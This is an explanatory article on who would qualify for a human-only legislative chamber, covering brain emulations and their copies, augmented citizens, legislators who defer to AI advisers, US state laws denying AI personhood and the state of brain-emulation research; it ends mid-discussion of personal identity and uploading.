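# Who would qualify for a human-only legislative chamber: brain emulations, augmented people and legislators who rely on AI

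## Why a legislature might reserve seats for humans, and which cases are hard to classify

A human-only chamber is a legislative chamber, or a block of seats in one, reserved for humans. No country has one by that name or needs one yet, since only humans sit in parliaments, and election law has rarely had to define "human". In a possible future where minds that run on computers have political rights, a legislature might want to guarantee humans a place. It would then need an eligibility rule, and the people drafting it would soon face hard cases, such as a citizen who has replaced their brain with software, or a member with an ordinary body who votes however an AI system recommends. Researchers have published very little on how to write such a rule, but rather more on the problem behind it, which is that digital voters could multiply.

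A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Engineers might design one as an AI or copy one from a brain. A brain emulation, also called an upload, is a digital mind made by scanning a particular person's brain and running a working model of it. A copy group is all the running copies that derive from one person or one digital mind.

One argument for giving such minds a vote is that they would live under the same laws as everyone else. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a digital mind whose mental makeup resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma cannot vote or own property, and she is not even allowed to form political opinions, because the company that made her doesn't want to annoy any users. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful disenfranchisement and list it among the wrongs that AI developers might commit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar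 (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Persons*, using the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a full member of society is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that a machine could have both capacities without feeling anything, though they do not think any current AI system has them.

### How copying breaks one person, one vote

Equal voting assumes that persons can be counted. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that democratic theory assumes each citizen persists as a single individual in a more or less continuous body, which is rarely in doubt for humans. A digital person could split into any number of duplicates, merge them again, or go back to a saved copy of an earlier self. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains, and so to how many votes it should have. People have discussed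 this problem in relation to uploads for some time. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked readers how much of democracy could or should survive if one person can become many.

Suppose a country with ten million human voters gave the vote to one digital mind and to every copy of it. If the number of copies kept doubling, it would pass sixteen million at the twenty-fourth doubling, and the copies would outvote the humans. This could happen without any voter changing their mind, as long as someone paid for the hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) conclude more generally, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

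The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman give the fullest version of the argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They argue that digital minds could multiply quickly, because software can be copied exactly and almost instantly wherever there is hardware to run it, and manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as its output covers the cost. The digital population could then grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in centuries. Under ordinary democratic principles, the resulting digital supermajority would be entitled to political control, including control over welfare payments and the system of property rights.

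Three years later, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) added that the makers of digital minds may be able to choose what those minds want. Once it is possible to "mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause", they argue, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Either step would prevent people from buying elections this way, which requires both that anyone may create new voters and that every new voter counts equally. If both conditions hold, the result goes to whoever can afford the most copies.

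Shulman and Bostrom also respond to the suspicion that restricting digital minds is plain prejudice against machines. They imagine humans who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, or who could make exact adult duplicates of themselves. They expect that human societies would limit reproduction in the first case and amend their constitutions in the second, so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most "voting-clones". If those restrictions would be fair to humans with such powers, similar ones may be fair to digital minds.

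Regulating the creation of digital minds would be hard to enforce, although it seems gentler than modifying equal voting because it leaves the franchise alone. Bostrom and Shulman think that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running a digital mind, including privately owned computers. They also expect some illegal copying and suggest that the resulting copies might face limits on their political power. A country that regulated creation could therefore end up modifying equal voting as well, at least for the illegal copies.

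The bluntest way to modify equal voting is to give digital minds no vote. Since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills that would deny AI systems legal personhood in advance, according to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar. The law already restricts companies in a comparable way, letting them sue but not vote. One reason, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), is that a corporate vote would amount to extra votes for the people in charge of the corporation. Giving votes to ten thousand obedient digital minds would likewise give extra votes to the firm that controlled them. But Emma's vote would be her own if she were free to think for herself, so a blanket ban would not resolve her complaint. Other options include making the members of a copy group share a vote, or setting up separate constitutional orders for humans and artificial persons, which Howells-Whitaker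 and Lazar raise but leave open.

Reserved human seats fall between exclusion and full equality. Digital minds could vote and stand for the rest of the legislature, while humans kept a part of it that no amount of copying could dilute. This is an inference from Shulman and Bostrom's dilemma, not something they propose, and it appeals only to someone who thinks both that digital minds should have some political power and that humans should not lose all of theirs. How much the seats protect humans depends on the powers that come with them. A tenth of the seats in a single chamber would give humans a voice but could leave them losing every vote, while a human-only second chamber could block any law if its consent were required.

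The obvious objection to reserving seats for humans is that it is discriminatory. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. Part of their answer is that many digital minds would differ so much from human ones that treating them differently need not be unjust. They concede that this argument doesn't apply to brain emulations, which would be very similar to the people they came from. They still think that preserving some privileges for humans could be defensible as a practical compromise, and compare this to the protection that societies give to minorities with expensive needs. The objection is therefore strongest when the rule excludes brain emulations, which are also among the hardest cases to classify.

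### What experts expected in 2025

Whether any of this will come up depends on whether digital minds arrive and get rights. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about both in February and March 2025. They were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

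| What participants estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Probability that anyone ever creates one | 73% |
| Probability that one exists by 2030 | 20% |
| Probability that one exists by 2040 | 40% |
| Probability that one exists by 2050 | 50% |
| Probability that one exists by 2100 | 65% |
| Share of citizens who will favour civil rights for digital minds, ten years after the first one | 30% |

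These estimates are probably too high, because Caviola and Saad recruited largely through digital-minds research groups and AI organisations. They warn that the sample likely overrepresents people who find the subject plausible or important. The groups also differed widely. For 2040, the AI research and policy experts gave a median of 50%, while the seven professional forecasters gave 15%, though seven is a small sample.

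The last row is a forecast of public opinion among biological humans, not a count of the experts who favour such rights themselves. It assumes that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. Only a tenth of those who answered expected a majority of citizens to support civil rights, and the question's example was self-ownership, which does not include a vote. On these forecasts, a legislature full of digital members is unlikely soon. But the same participants thought that within five years of the first digital mind, the collective capacity of all digital minds for welfare could equal that of a billion humans (again a median), so the number of digital minds could grow much faster than public sympathy for them.

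Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey judged that brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to support experience in principle, and that machine-learning systems were most likely to come first. If they are right, the first non-humans to claim a seat would have no human past and would be easy to classify, and uploads would come later. Caviola and Saad considered telling participants how to count digital minds, but gave up partly because they struggled to find a suitable criterion. This difficulty will be familiar to anyone who has to keep an electoral register.

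### Three questions in one phrase

A "human-only" requirement covers at least three questions: who may sit, who may elect the member, and who in fact decides how the seat votes. These had different answers in a Colombian election in March 2026, when an AI character called Gaitana campaigned for a seat reserved for Indigenous communities. Its creator was Carlos Redondo, a member of the Zenú people, as Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* reported. Colombian law does not let non-humans register, so Redondo and another person stood as the candidates on paper, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*. They lost, with Gaitana taking fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seat, as Acosta (2026), in *‘Gaitana IA’*, reported. Had they won, a human would have sat, elected by voters who marked the letters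 "IA", and members of the project would have decided the vote on each bill by online majority, with an AI as the public face.

An eligibility rule sets out who may sit in the chamber. It needs a criterion, which is the property members must have, such as a biological body or human birth. It also needs an eligibility test, which is the procedure for checking whether a claimant has that property. A legislature can get one right and the other wrong. For example, a DNA sample might show quite reliably that a claimant's body is human without showing anything about what does the thinking inside it.

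A legislature that reserves seats for humans must also decide who may vote for the members who hold them. It can use a joint electorate, in which all voters take part, or a separate electorate, in which only members of the protected group do. If nine voters in ten are digital and the electorate is joint, humans will hold every reserved seat, but digital voters will choose which humans. Adding digital voters by copying would then affect elections as much as it did before the seats were reserved.

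Who decides is the hardest question to put into law. An AI adviser is an AI system outside the legislator's body that the legislator consults about speeches, bills or votes. Consulting one is fairly harmless, but a legislator may also defer to it, which means adopting its conclusion without a judgement of their own that could have changed the result. A seat is nominally human if its holder meets the eligibility rule while someone or something else decides how to use it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a scenario of this kind. AI politicians cannot yet run for office, so they advise human politicians, who all but promise in public to rubber-stamp the advice. These human politicians would pass any test of humanity that a legislature could devise. The scenario is uncomfortable because the economy improves and many people benefit, so voters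 have little reason to object.

### Seven test cases

The following seven claimants test different parts of the rule. The fourth and fifth are augmented people, meaning biological humans with implanted or attached devices that carry out or alter part of their thinking.

1. An unaugmented citizen, with a biological body and no device in the brain. A rule that turns this person away has failed.
2. A citizen whose brain the scanner destroyed, and who now runs as an emulation. Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation can amount to survival, much like waking from a coma. Someone who disagrees sees a dead citizen and a new digital mind with the citizen's memories.
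3. Three copies of that emulation, all running at once. Each has the same claim to the original's name and citizenship.
4. A citizen whose implants do half the work of the brain. The body is human and the life has been continuous, but a good deal of the thinking happens in hardware.
5. A citizen whose implant its maker can alter remotely. The device may do very little; what matters is who holds the controls.
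6. A biological citizen who always votes as an AI adviser says. There is no implant to find, and the member may be perfectly open about it.
7. A biological human whom digital sponsors brought into being and raised to hold a seat. This is a slow, fleshly version of the mass-produced voter, and it would satisfy a rule that asked only about body and birth.

Most of these people do not exist in 2026, though the unaugmented citizen does. The emulation and its copies do not. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, writing in July 2026, call humans the only entities known to have the higher mental faculties that ground personhood, and a working emulation of a person would be another. Brain implants exist, but they stimulate tissue or read signals from it, and none can do anything close to half the brain's work. Remote alteration exists in a mild form, since doctors can use the internet to adjust some of the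 brain stimulators that treat Parkinson's disease. The member who always follows an AI adviser needs no new technology. Legislators already use AI for some of their work, but Gaitana, the closest anyone has come to attempting this, would have followed a poll instead. The biological half of the seventh case is routine medicine, since clinics already conceive children in a laboratory and surrogates carry them, but the digital sponsors do not exist.

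## Choosing what the eligibility rule should measure

Whether an emulated citizen belongs in a human-only chamber depends on why the chamber exists. A legislature might create one for at least four reasons, and they lead to different rules.

The eligibility rule might be meant to stop people from multiplying votes by copying emulations. Being human matters for this purpose because humans reproduce slowly. A new human voter takes about eighteen years to raise, and the parents can't choose the voter's opinions. An emulation that nobody could copy wouldn't pose this risk.

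Another purpose is to protect interests that come with a biological body. Humans need food, clean air and medicine, while digital minds need hardware and electricity. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a digital mind will cost far less to sustain. They imagine an energy budget that could keep either one human alive for a month or ten digital minds running for a year, and say that in a shortage this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds. A digital majority might accept that argument in good faith. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that competition could push wages down to what a machine needs to keep running, which may be too little for a human to live on.

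The legislature might instead want to reserve some decisions for humans, such as whether to go to war or amend the constitution. People who hold this view care about who makes the judgement, so they can admit that other minds would decide better and still want humans to decide.

The last purpose is to honour a settlement with the people who were there first. Humans who agreed to share political power might ask in return for guaranteed representation for themselves and perhaps for their heirs. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something similar for wealth, that existing humanity should control a significant share of all accessible resources, for example 10%, but they do not extend the idea to seats in a legislature.

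### Five criteria and seven claimants

A drafter has to turn the purpose into a property that someone can check. Five candidates seem worth considering.

- Biological body: a living human organism, brain included, does the claimant's thinking.
- Human birth or descent: the claimant was born to human parents or, on a looser version, derives from someone who was.
- Citizenship before a cut-off date: the claimant was already a citizen on a fixed day, such as the day the chamber was founded.
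- Human-like psychology: the claimant thinks, feels and wants things much as ordinary humans do.
- Impossible to copy: nobody can make a second running version of the claimant's mind.

The table applies them to the seven test cases. It assumes that the cut-off is the day the chamber was founded, that the first six cases involve people who were citizens by then, and that the digital sponsors began raising their candidate afterwards.

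| Claimant | Biological body | Birth or descent | Citizen before cut-off | Human-like psychology | Impossible to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emulation of a citizen | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Three copies of that emulation | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Citizen whose implants do half the brain's work | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Probably | In part |
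| Citizen whose implant its maker can alter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citizen who always votes as an AI adviser says | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human whom digital sponsors raised for the seat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

All five criteria admit the unaugmented citizen, as they should. Unfortunately, they also admit the citizen with the alterable implant and the citizen who obeys an AI adviser. The implant's maker might change how its user thinks on the morning of a vote, and the citizen who obeys the adviser has given up deciding. The criteria describe what a member is or where the member came from, so none of them excludes a member whom someone else controls. A legislature that wants humans to make its decisions will also need rules about control and conduct.

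The criteria give the most divided results for the emulation. It has no biological body, and anyone with the file can copy it, so it fails those two criteria outright. Whether it meets the birth and citizenship criteria depends on whether it is the same person as the citizen whose brain the scanner destroyed, and theories of personal identity differ on that. If it is the same person, it was born in a hospital and has been on the electoral register for decades, but otherwise it has existed only since someone started it last week.

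An accurate emulation would meet the psychological criterion at first, but might not keep meeting it. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with human-like abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people. Even at a thousand times human speed, a member would experience almost three years between one day's sitting and the next. A drafter who chose this criterion would have to decide whether such a mind still counts as human-like.

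The three copies get the same entries as the single emulation, but for two of the criteria the dispute is harder to settle. Someone who believes that people survive uploading may still doubt that three separate minds can all be the one citizen who was on the register. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, though they think closely related instances may share some rights and responsibilities. If the copies are instances of one person, they might have to share one right to stand for election. The psychological criterion would admit all three copies and any number of further ones.

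Replacing half of a citizen's brain with implants doesn't change their birth or nationality. It is unclear whether a human organism is still doing the thinking, and the answer depends on how much replacement the rule allows. If the implants do exactly what the lost tissue did, the person's psychology should be much the same. Only the part of the mind that runs on hardware can be copied.

Only the cut-off date keeps out the human whom digital sponsors raised for the seat. It also keeps out everyone else born since the chamber was founded, so the chamber would run out of eligible members in about a century. If the legislature let descendants inherit eligibility, the sponsors could produce an eligible child with eggs and sperm from people who qualified.

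A descent test is also flawed, because digital minds can descend from humans too. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes Emma, a digital mind built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her initial settings are averages across their brains, and she becomes coherent only after the equivalent of millions of years of processing. She doesn't continue any one donor's life, yet she derives from humans more completely than any child does from two parents. If the rule just said "of human descent", she could argue that she qualifies, whereas "born to human parents" would exclude her.

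The copying criterion may not last, because once scanners can turn a brain into an emulation, biological humans can be copied too. The first such scanners may destroy the original, but if a later one left the brain unharmed, nobody would qualify. The rule would then have to measure how cheap and fast copying is, and the legislature would have to update it as prices fell.

The choice of criterion therefore depends on the purpose of the seats. If the only worry is copying, a biological criterion excludes too much. Requiring each group of copies to share one vote and one right to stand would solve the problem and leave a lone emulation eligible. If the seats are meant to protect people who need food and air, a biological body is the natural criterion. If they are meant to honour a settlement, the cut-off date fits best, and the emulated citizen has a decent claim to be one of the people who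 made that settlement. The last two purposes conflict over this citizen, so a drafter who wants to serve both will have to rank them.

### Equal moral status and unequal political rights

Bostrom and Shulman offer two principles for avoiding unfair discrimination against digital minds. Both concern moral status, which a being has if its interests matter to some degree for its own sake.

Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that implements them. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, two beings also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence.

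The substrate principle weighs against the biological-body criterion, which distinguishes a citizen from a perfect emulation of that citizen only by what they are made of. The ontogeny principle likewise weighs against the criterion of human birth and descent. A cut-off date is less open to these objections because it depends on when someone became a citizen, but a date that no digital mind could meet is in effect a rule about origins. The criterion of human-like psychology fits both principles well because it concerns how a mind works. The copying criterion concerns a real difference in what the citizen and the emulation can do, even though that difference comes from the substrate.

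Both principles apply only if the beings have the same experience. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, because they think the right computation can produce a mind in silicon as well as in neurons. Someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can accept both principles but deny that they cover any emulation. Bostrom and Shulman also mention possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, so that a baby has a higher status than its mental capacities alone would give it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks moral status can also depend on how easily a being might have turned out otherwise, which would give a severely cognitively disabled human a higher status than an animal with similar abilities.

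Even where the principles apply, they do not require treating everyone the same. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a life-saving treatment that should perhaps go to a younger patient, who has more to gain, though an older one matters just as much. People may also owe more to their families or to those they have made promises to. The law may also have practical reasons to treat equals differently, as with the limits Bostrom and Shulman suggest for illegal copies.

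Political rights already depend on more than moral status. A child and a foreign visitor have the same moral status as an adult citizen, but neither can sit in most parliaments. Lawmakers can defend both exclusions on relevant grounds, such as maturity or membership of the country. A human-only chamber needs a reason of the same kind, and being made of silicon is not enough if the silicon makes no difference to anything the chamber does.

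### The comparison with racial privilege

Critics object that a biological criterion gives power to one group because of a physical trait unrelated to how well anyone governs, as many racial laws did. An emulation of a former citizen may remember voting and may even have held a seat in the chamber before the scan. The scan need not have changed their opinions or judgement. Defenders can reply that emulations can be copied, that the criterion is a political compromise, or that humans have special ties to one another.

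One reply is that digital minds can be copied, so they can multiply in a way that no race can. Racists have often warned that some other group would outbreed them, so a legislature should ask for evidence that the difference is real and large. In this case it would be, given how quickly computers can copy software. The reply also applies to the former citizen, whose file anyone could duplicate, but it mainly justifies controls on duplication. This reason for excluding the former citizen disappears if the state can ensure that only one version of them is running, and is much stronger if it can't.

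The reply from compromise covers more people but is weaker. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a society may need to limit how it applies their principles to reach a politically feasible and widely acceptable settlement. They also say the principles' most important purpose is to prevent digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste. An emulation that could vote and stand in elections for the rest of the legislature would be far from belonging to such a caste, but one with no political rights at all could fairly say that the settlement had excluded it.

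Their argument about resources helps explain why digital minds might agree to such a deal. Suppose that humans kept 0.01% of all resources and the rest went to beings who gain far more from them than humans do. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would find this almost as good as giving those beings everything. It might also satisfy most ordinary human wishes, because the total would be so vast. A few reserved seats could be a similarly small concession, although digital citizens would give up much more if the chamber could veto every law. The same reasoning helps the former citizen's case, since humans would give up very little by admitting emulated citizens if only a handful want to stand. But a compromise can be feasible and still be unfair, and politicians have defended racial exclusion as a necessary compromise too.

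The third reply compares humans to a family. Bostrom and Shulman note that parents can have special obligations to their own children while recognising that other children have the same moral status. Perhaps humans may similarly favour one another. But a parent's duty comes from an actual relationship, and a voter has no such relationship with most of the eight billion other humans. A racist could make the same appeal to kinship. The argument may even support letting the former citizen stay, because they have special ties to many humans, including their spouse, children and old constituents.

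None of the three replies gives a strong reason for permanently excluding a single, uncopied emulation of a former citizen. The interests of people with bodies give a better one. Some electoral systems require representatives to live in the district they represent, without implying that outsiders matter less. A chamber that protects people who can starve or catch pneumonia might likewise want members who can. The emulation may remember hunger and have children who still feel it, but someone who has moved out of a district may also remember living there and have children who still do, and a residency rule excludes them anyway. I don't think this fully answers the charge of discrimination, but it does give the biological requirement some connection to the chamber's work.

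### How US personhood laws define a human

The drafter of an eligibility rule for a human-only chamber needs a definition of a human being or a natural person. US state laws against AI personhood offer little help, because they mostly concern legal personhood. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts a dozen states that have considered such bills and four that have passed them (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee). *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) explains that the dominant legal theory treats anything with legal rights or duties as a person, including corporations and ships. Under that theory, a company could claim a seat in a chamber open to every "person".

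Idaho's 2022 law has no such definition. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) bars "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" from receiving personhood. The first draft barred "animals", and Liebman suggests that its sponsor added "nonhuman" after realising that humans are animals too. The law doesn't define artificial intelligence either. A court could treat an emulation as AI, or treat the computer that runs it as an inanimate object. The emulation's lawyers could answer that its intelligence developed in a human brain and is not artificial. An augmented person almost certainly remains a person in Idaho, since nothing in the text removes personhood from a human with an implant.

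Utah comes closest to a usable definition. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) defines a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens". It bars courts, the legislature and other government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in a list of things that includes AI, inanimate objects, land and weather. The last item on the list is any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being. Taxonomic domains are biologists' broadest groups of living things, so this item covers bacteria and oak trees but probably not software. An emulation would have trouble showing that it belongs to Homo sapiens, but to apply the ban the state would still have to show that it is an AI or an inanimate object, and the chapter defines neither term.

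An augmented person still meets Utah's definition, because an implant doesn't change anyone's species. The definition sets no limit on how much of the brain may be hardware, so it wouldn't help decide whether the citizen with half a brain's worth of implants still qualifies. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged the law in January 2025. According to Liebman, a trial court dismissed the case that May as unsuitable for a court to decide.

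North Dakota passed a milder law. An earlier draft declared that an individual's rights were "superior and not equal" to those of AI, animals and corporations, and it prohibited personhood for all of them. The version that passed only defines words. In the North Dakota Century Code's *General Principles and Definitions*, an "individual" is a human being, and a "person" includes an individual but not AI, an inanimate object or "an animal". Because the exclusion isn't limited to nonhuman animals, a very literal reading would both include and exclude humans. AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood, but Liebman points out that North Dakota's does not prohibit anyone from granting it. The chapter does not define "human being". An augmented person would fit the ordinary meaning, and a court would have to decide whether an emulation does.

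Tennessee's law, from April 2026, is the worst of the four for emulations. FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, summarises it as excluding AI, computer algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person". An emulation is a program running on hardware, so it would be very hard to argue that the list doesn't cover it. An earlier draft, stored by the bill tracker LegiPlex, went further and defined a natural person as a living member of Homo sapiens. The official summary of the enacted law mentions only "person", which suggests that legislators dropped the other definition. A citizen with an implant is still a human being who uses a machine, but it is unclear from the summary how the law would treat someone whose brain is mostly machine.

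The Tennessee sponsors had elections in mind. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office. It does not discuss emulations or people with brain implants.

More laws may follow. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). LegiPlex's entry, *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026), ends with a referral in April and shows no enactment. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). The bill would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. Camuel is a Democrat, whereas Democrats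 in Idaho and Utah voted 34 to 3 against the laws there, by Liebman's count.

The Regulatory Review objects that laws denying AI personhood settle the question permanently. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, but the objection could be nearly true of a human-only chamber. If changing the eligibility rule required the chamber's consent, its members could block every attempt to admit emulations. AI Frontiers would prefer narrower laws, such as a ban only on AI voting. Even a narrow ban would leave a judge to decide whether an uploaded citizen is an AI, unless the law stated whether it covers brain emulations.

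## Deciding whether brain emulations and their copies qualify

A legislature that wants its law to cover brain emulations must first define them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as producing the same outputs as a brain by any means, whereas an emulation produces them by reproducing the brain's internal causes down to a chosen level of detail.

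A language model trained on someone's diary might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. A brain emulation of the diarist would have the memory or report that it was missing. So a chatbot trained on a dead citizen's letters would have no better claim to that citizen's place on the electoral register than a good impersonator would.

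### How to make an emulation

While the person is alive, researchers record the brain's activity to learn how its neurons behave. After death, they use chemicals to preserve the brain's structure, remove the brain and cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick. They image the slices with electron microscopes. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of how the neurons connect.

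Modellers turn the map into a running program. They choose equations for the neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) and adjust the equations until the program's activity matches the recordings. They also give the model a simulated or robotic body to compare its behaviour with the original's.

The destructive route to a brain emulation involves slicing the brain and scanning it, which destroys the original. A non-destructive route would need a scanner that could read every synapse in a living brain, but functional MRI cannot pick out single neurons. A gradual route would replace the brain a little at a time with hardware that does the same job, until no living tissue was left. Only the destructive route has produced synapse-level maps of whole brains, all of them from small animals.

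Future Timeline (2026) describes a study in which researchers preserved pig brains well enough to trace the connections between neurons, as long as they started within minutes of death. They did not recover any brain activity or memories. Because preservation has to begin so quickly, a citizen who wanted it would probably have to arrange the time of death in advance. The brain might then be stored for decades until a suitable scanner was available. By the time the emulation was running, officials would have taken the citizen's name off the register and heirs would have sold the house. An eligibility rule should therefore specify whether uploading can restore a dead citizen's rights or only continue a living citizen's.

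It is also unclear how much a scan has to capture. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. There was no clear consensus on which specific features matter. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports that 47% of the physicians surveyed found it implausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, while 27.9% found it at least somewhat plausible.

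Even an emulation made from a perfect scan might not have experiences. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving and reviving people, describes a dispute about what an emulation would need to have them. Some researchers think it would only need to compute the right outputs for each relevant part of the brain. Others think the parts of the machine must affect one another as the parts of a brain do, which might require brain-like chips. If the second group is right, an emulation on an ordinary server could have a citizen's opinions without experiencing anything.

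### How far the work has got

Scientists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far.

A map of the whole human brain is much further off. The largest piece mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and by 2025 people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers at the University of Warwick estimate that a human brain has around 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each, reconstructing them all would cost about $8.6 trillion. The images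 would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes.

Recording a brain's activity is harder to scale up than mapping its structure, because mapping can be done over years on a dead brain, while recording requires a living one. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. If they are right, the makers of a human emulation would have to infer much of how the citizen's neurons behaved from their structure, with few recordings to check against.

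In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes connecting a model of about 140,000 neurons to a virtual body. The fly walks towards food, stops to brush simulated dust off its antennae, then eats. But the model steers the body through only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 command neurons, and separately trained software works out the leg movements. What the fly sees has little effect on what it does. Hormones and learning are also largely missing, and a human emulation with the same gaps could not remember a committee hearing from the day before.

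Bingni Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded to Eon's announcement with a paper on a model that gave a fly's body a worm's brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) fed signals from the virtual fly's legs into a model of the worm's connectome and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's output into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. They think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, because all the learning took place in the translator. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy". If a simulated fly can walk realistically without being a faithful copy, a brain emulation's realistic conversation may also be poor evidence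 that it faithfully copies a person.

Shiu prefers to call the fly a "digital twin", but drafters should be wary of that term. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a project, announced in November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model would represent human brains in general, so it would not be an upload of any of the volunteers.

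The Allen Institute, a research organisation with a scientist among the report's contributors, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Bradley and Saad think detailed human emulations may take decades or never be feasible, but that AI could speed up the research. In their story about Emma, a company emulates a human brain when it is still far from possible to upload a particular person. If that happened, the first human-like emulations to ask for a seat would be blends of many donors, so they could not claim to continue the rights of any citizen.

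### Whether the citizen survives

Philosophers disagree about whether a citizen would survive being uploaded, and three kinds of theory are especially relevant.

On the biological view, a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. On the psychological view, a person lasts as long as their memories, intentions and character carry on in an unbroken chain. Robert Nozick proposed the closest-continuer view, on which a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does.

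| What happens | Biological view | Psychological view | Closest-continuer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner destroys the brain and one emulation runs | The citizen dies | The citizen survives | The citizen survives if the emulation is close enough |
| Hardware gradually replaces the brain, and the body is then discarded | The citizen dies with the organism | The citizen survives | The citizen survives if the result is close enough |
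| The scanner leaves the brain unharmed and an emulation also runs | The citizen is the biological person | Disputed, because two people continue one life | The citizen is the biological person |
| The scanner destroys the brain and several identical emulations run | The citizen dies | Disputed, because several people continue one life | The citizen does not survive, because the copies tie |

Derek Parfit discussed a case much like destructive uploading in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording it, and another machine builds a replica on Mars. Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival. The biological view implies that the traveller has died and the replica is a different person with the traveller's memories. On the closest-continuer view, the answer depends on how much weight we give to having the same body. If we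 give it a lot, an emulation may not be close enough to count as the same person, even when there is no other candidate.

Non-destructive scanning is a problem for the psychological view because the biological person and the emulation both continue the citizen's mental life, but two people can't both be the same citizen. Some versions of the view add the condition that a person survives only if there is no branching. Applied strictly, this condition implies that the scan ends the citizen's existence, which is hard to believe when the biological person gets up from the scanner and drives home. Nozick's view avoids this result because the biological person is the closer continuer. But it makes the emulation's identity depend on something outside it. An identical emulation would be the citizen if the scan had destroyed the brain, but not if the brain survived.

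In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers shows how these cases can support opposite conclusions. A pessimist can argue that after non-destructive uploading, the emulation is not the original person, who is still alive, and that killing the original wouldn't turn the emulation into them, so nobody survives destructive uploading.

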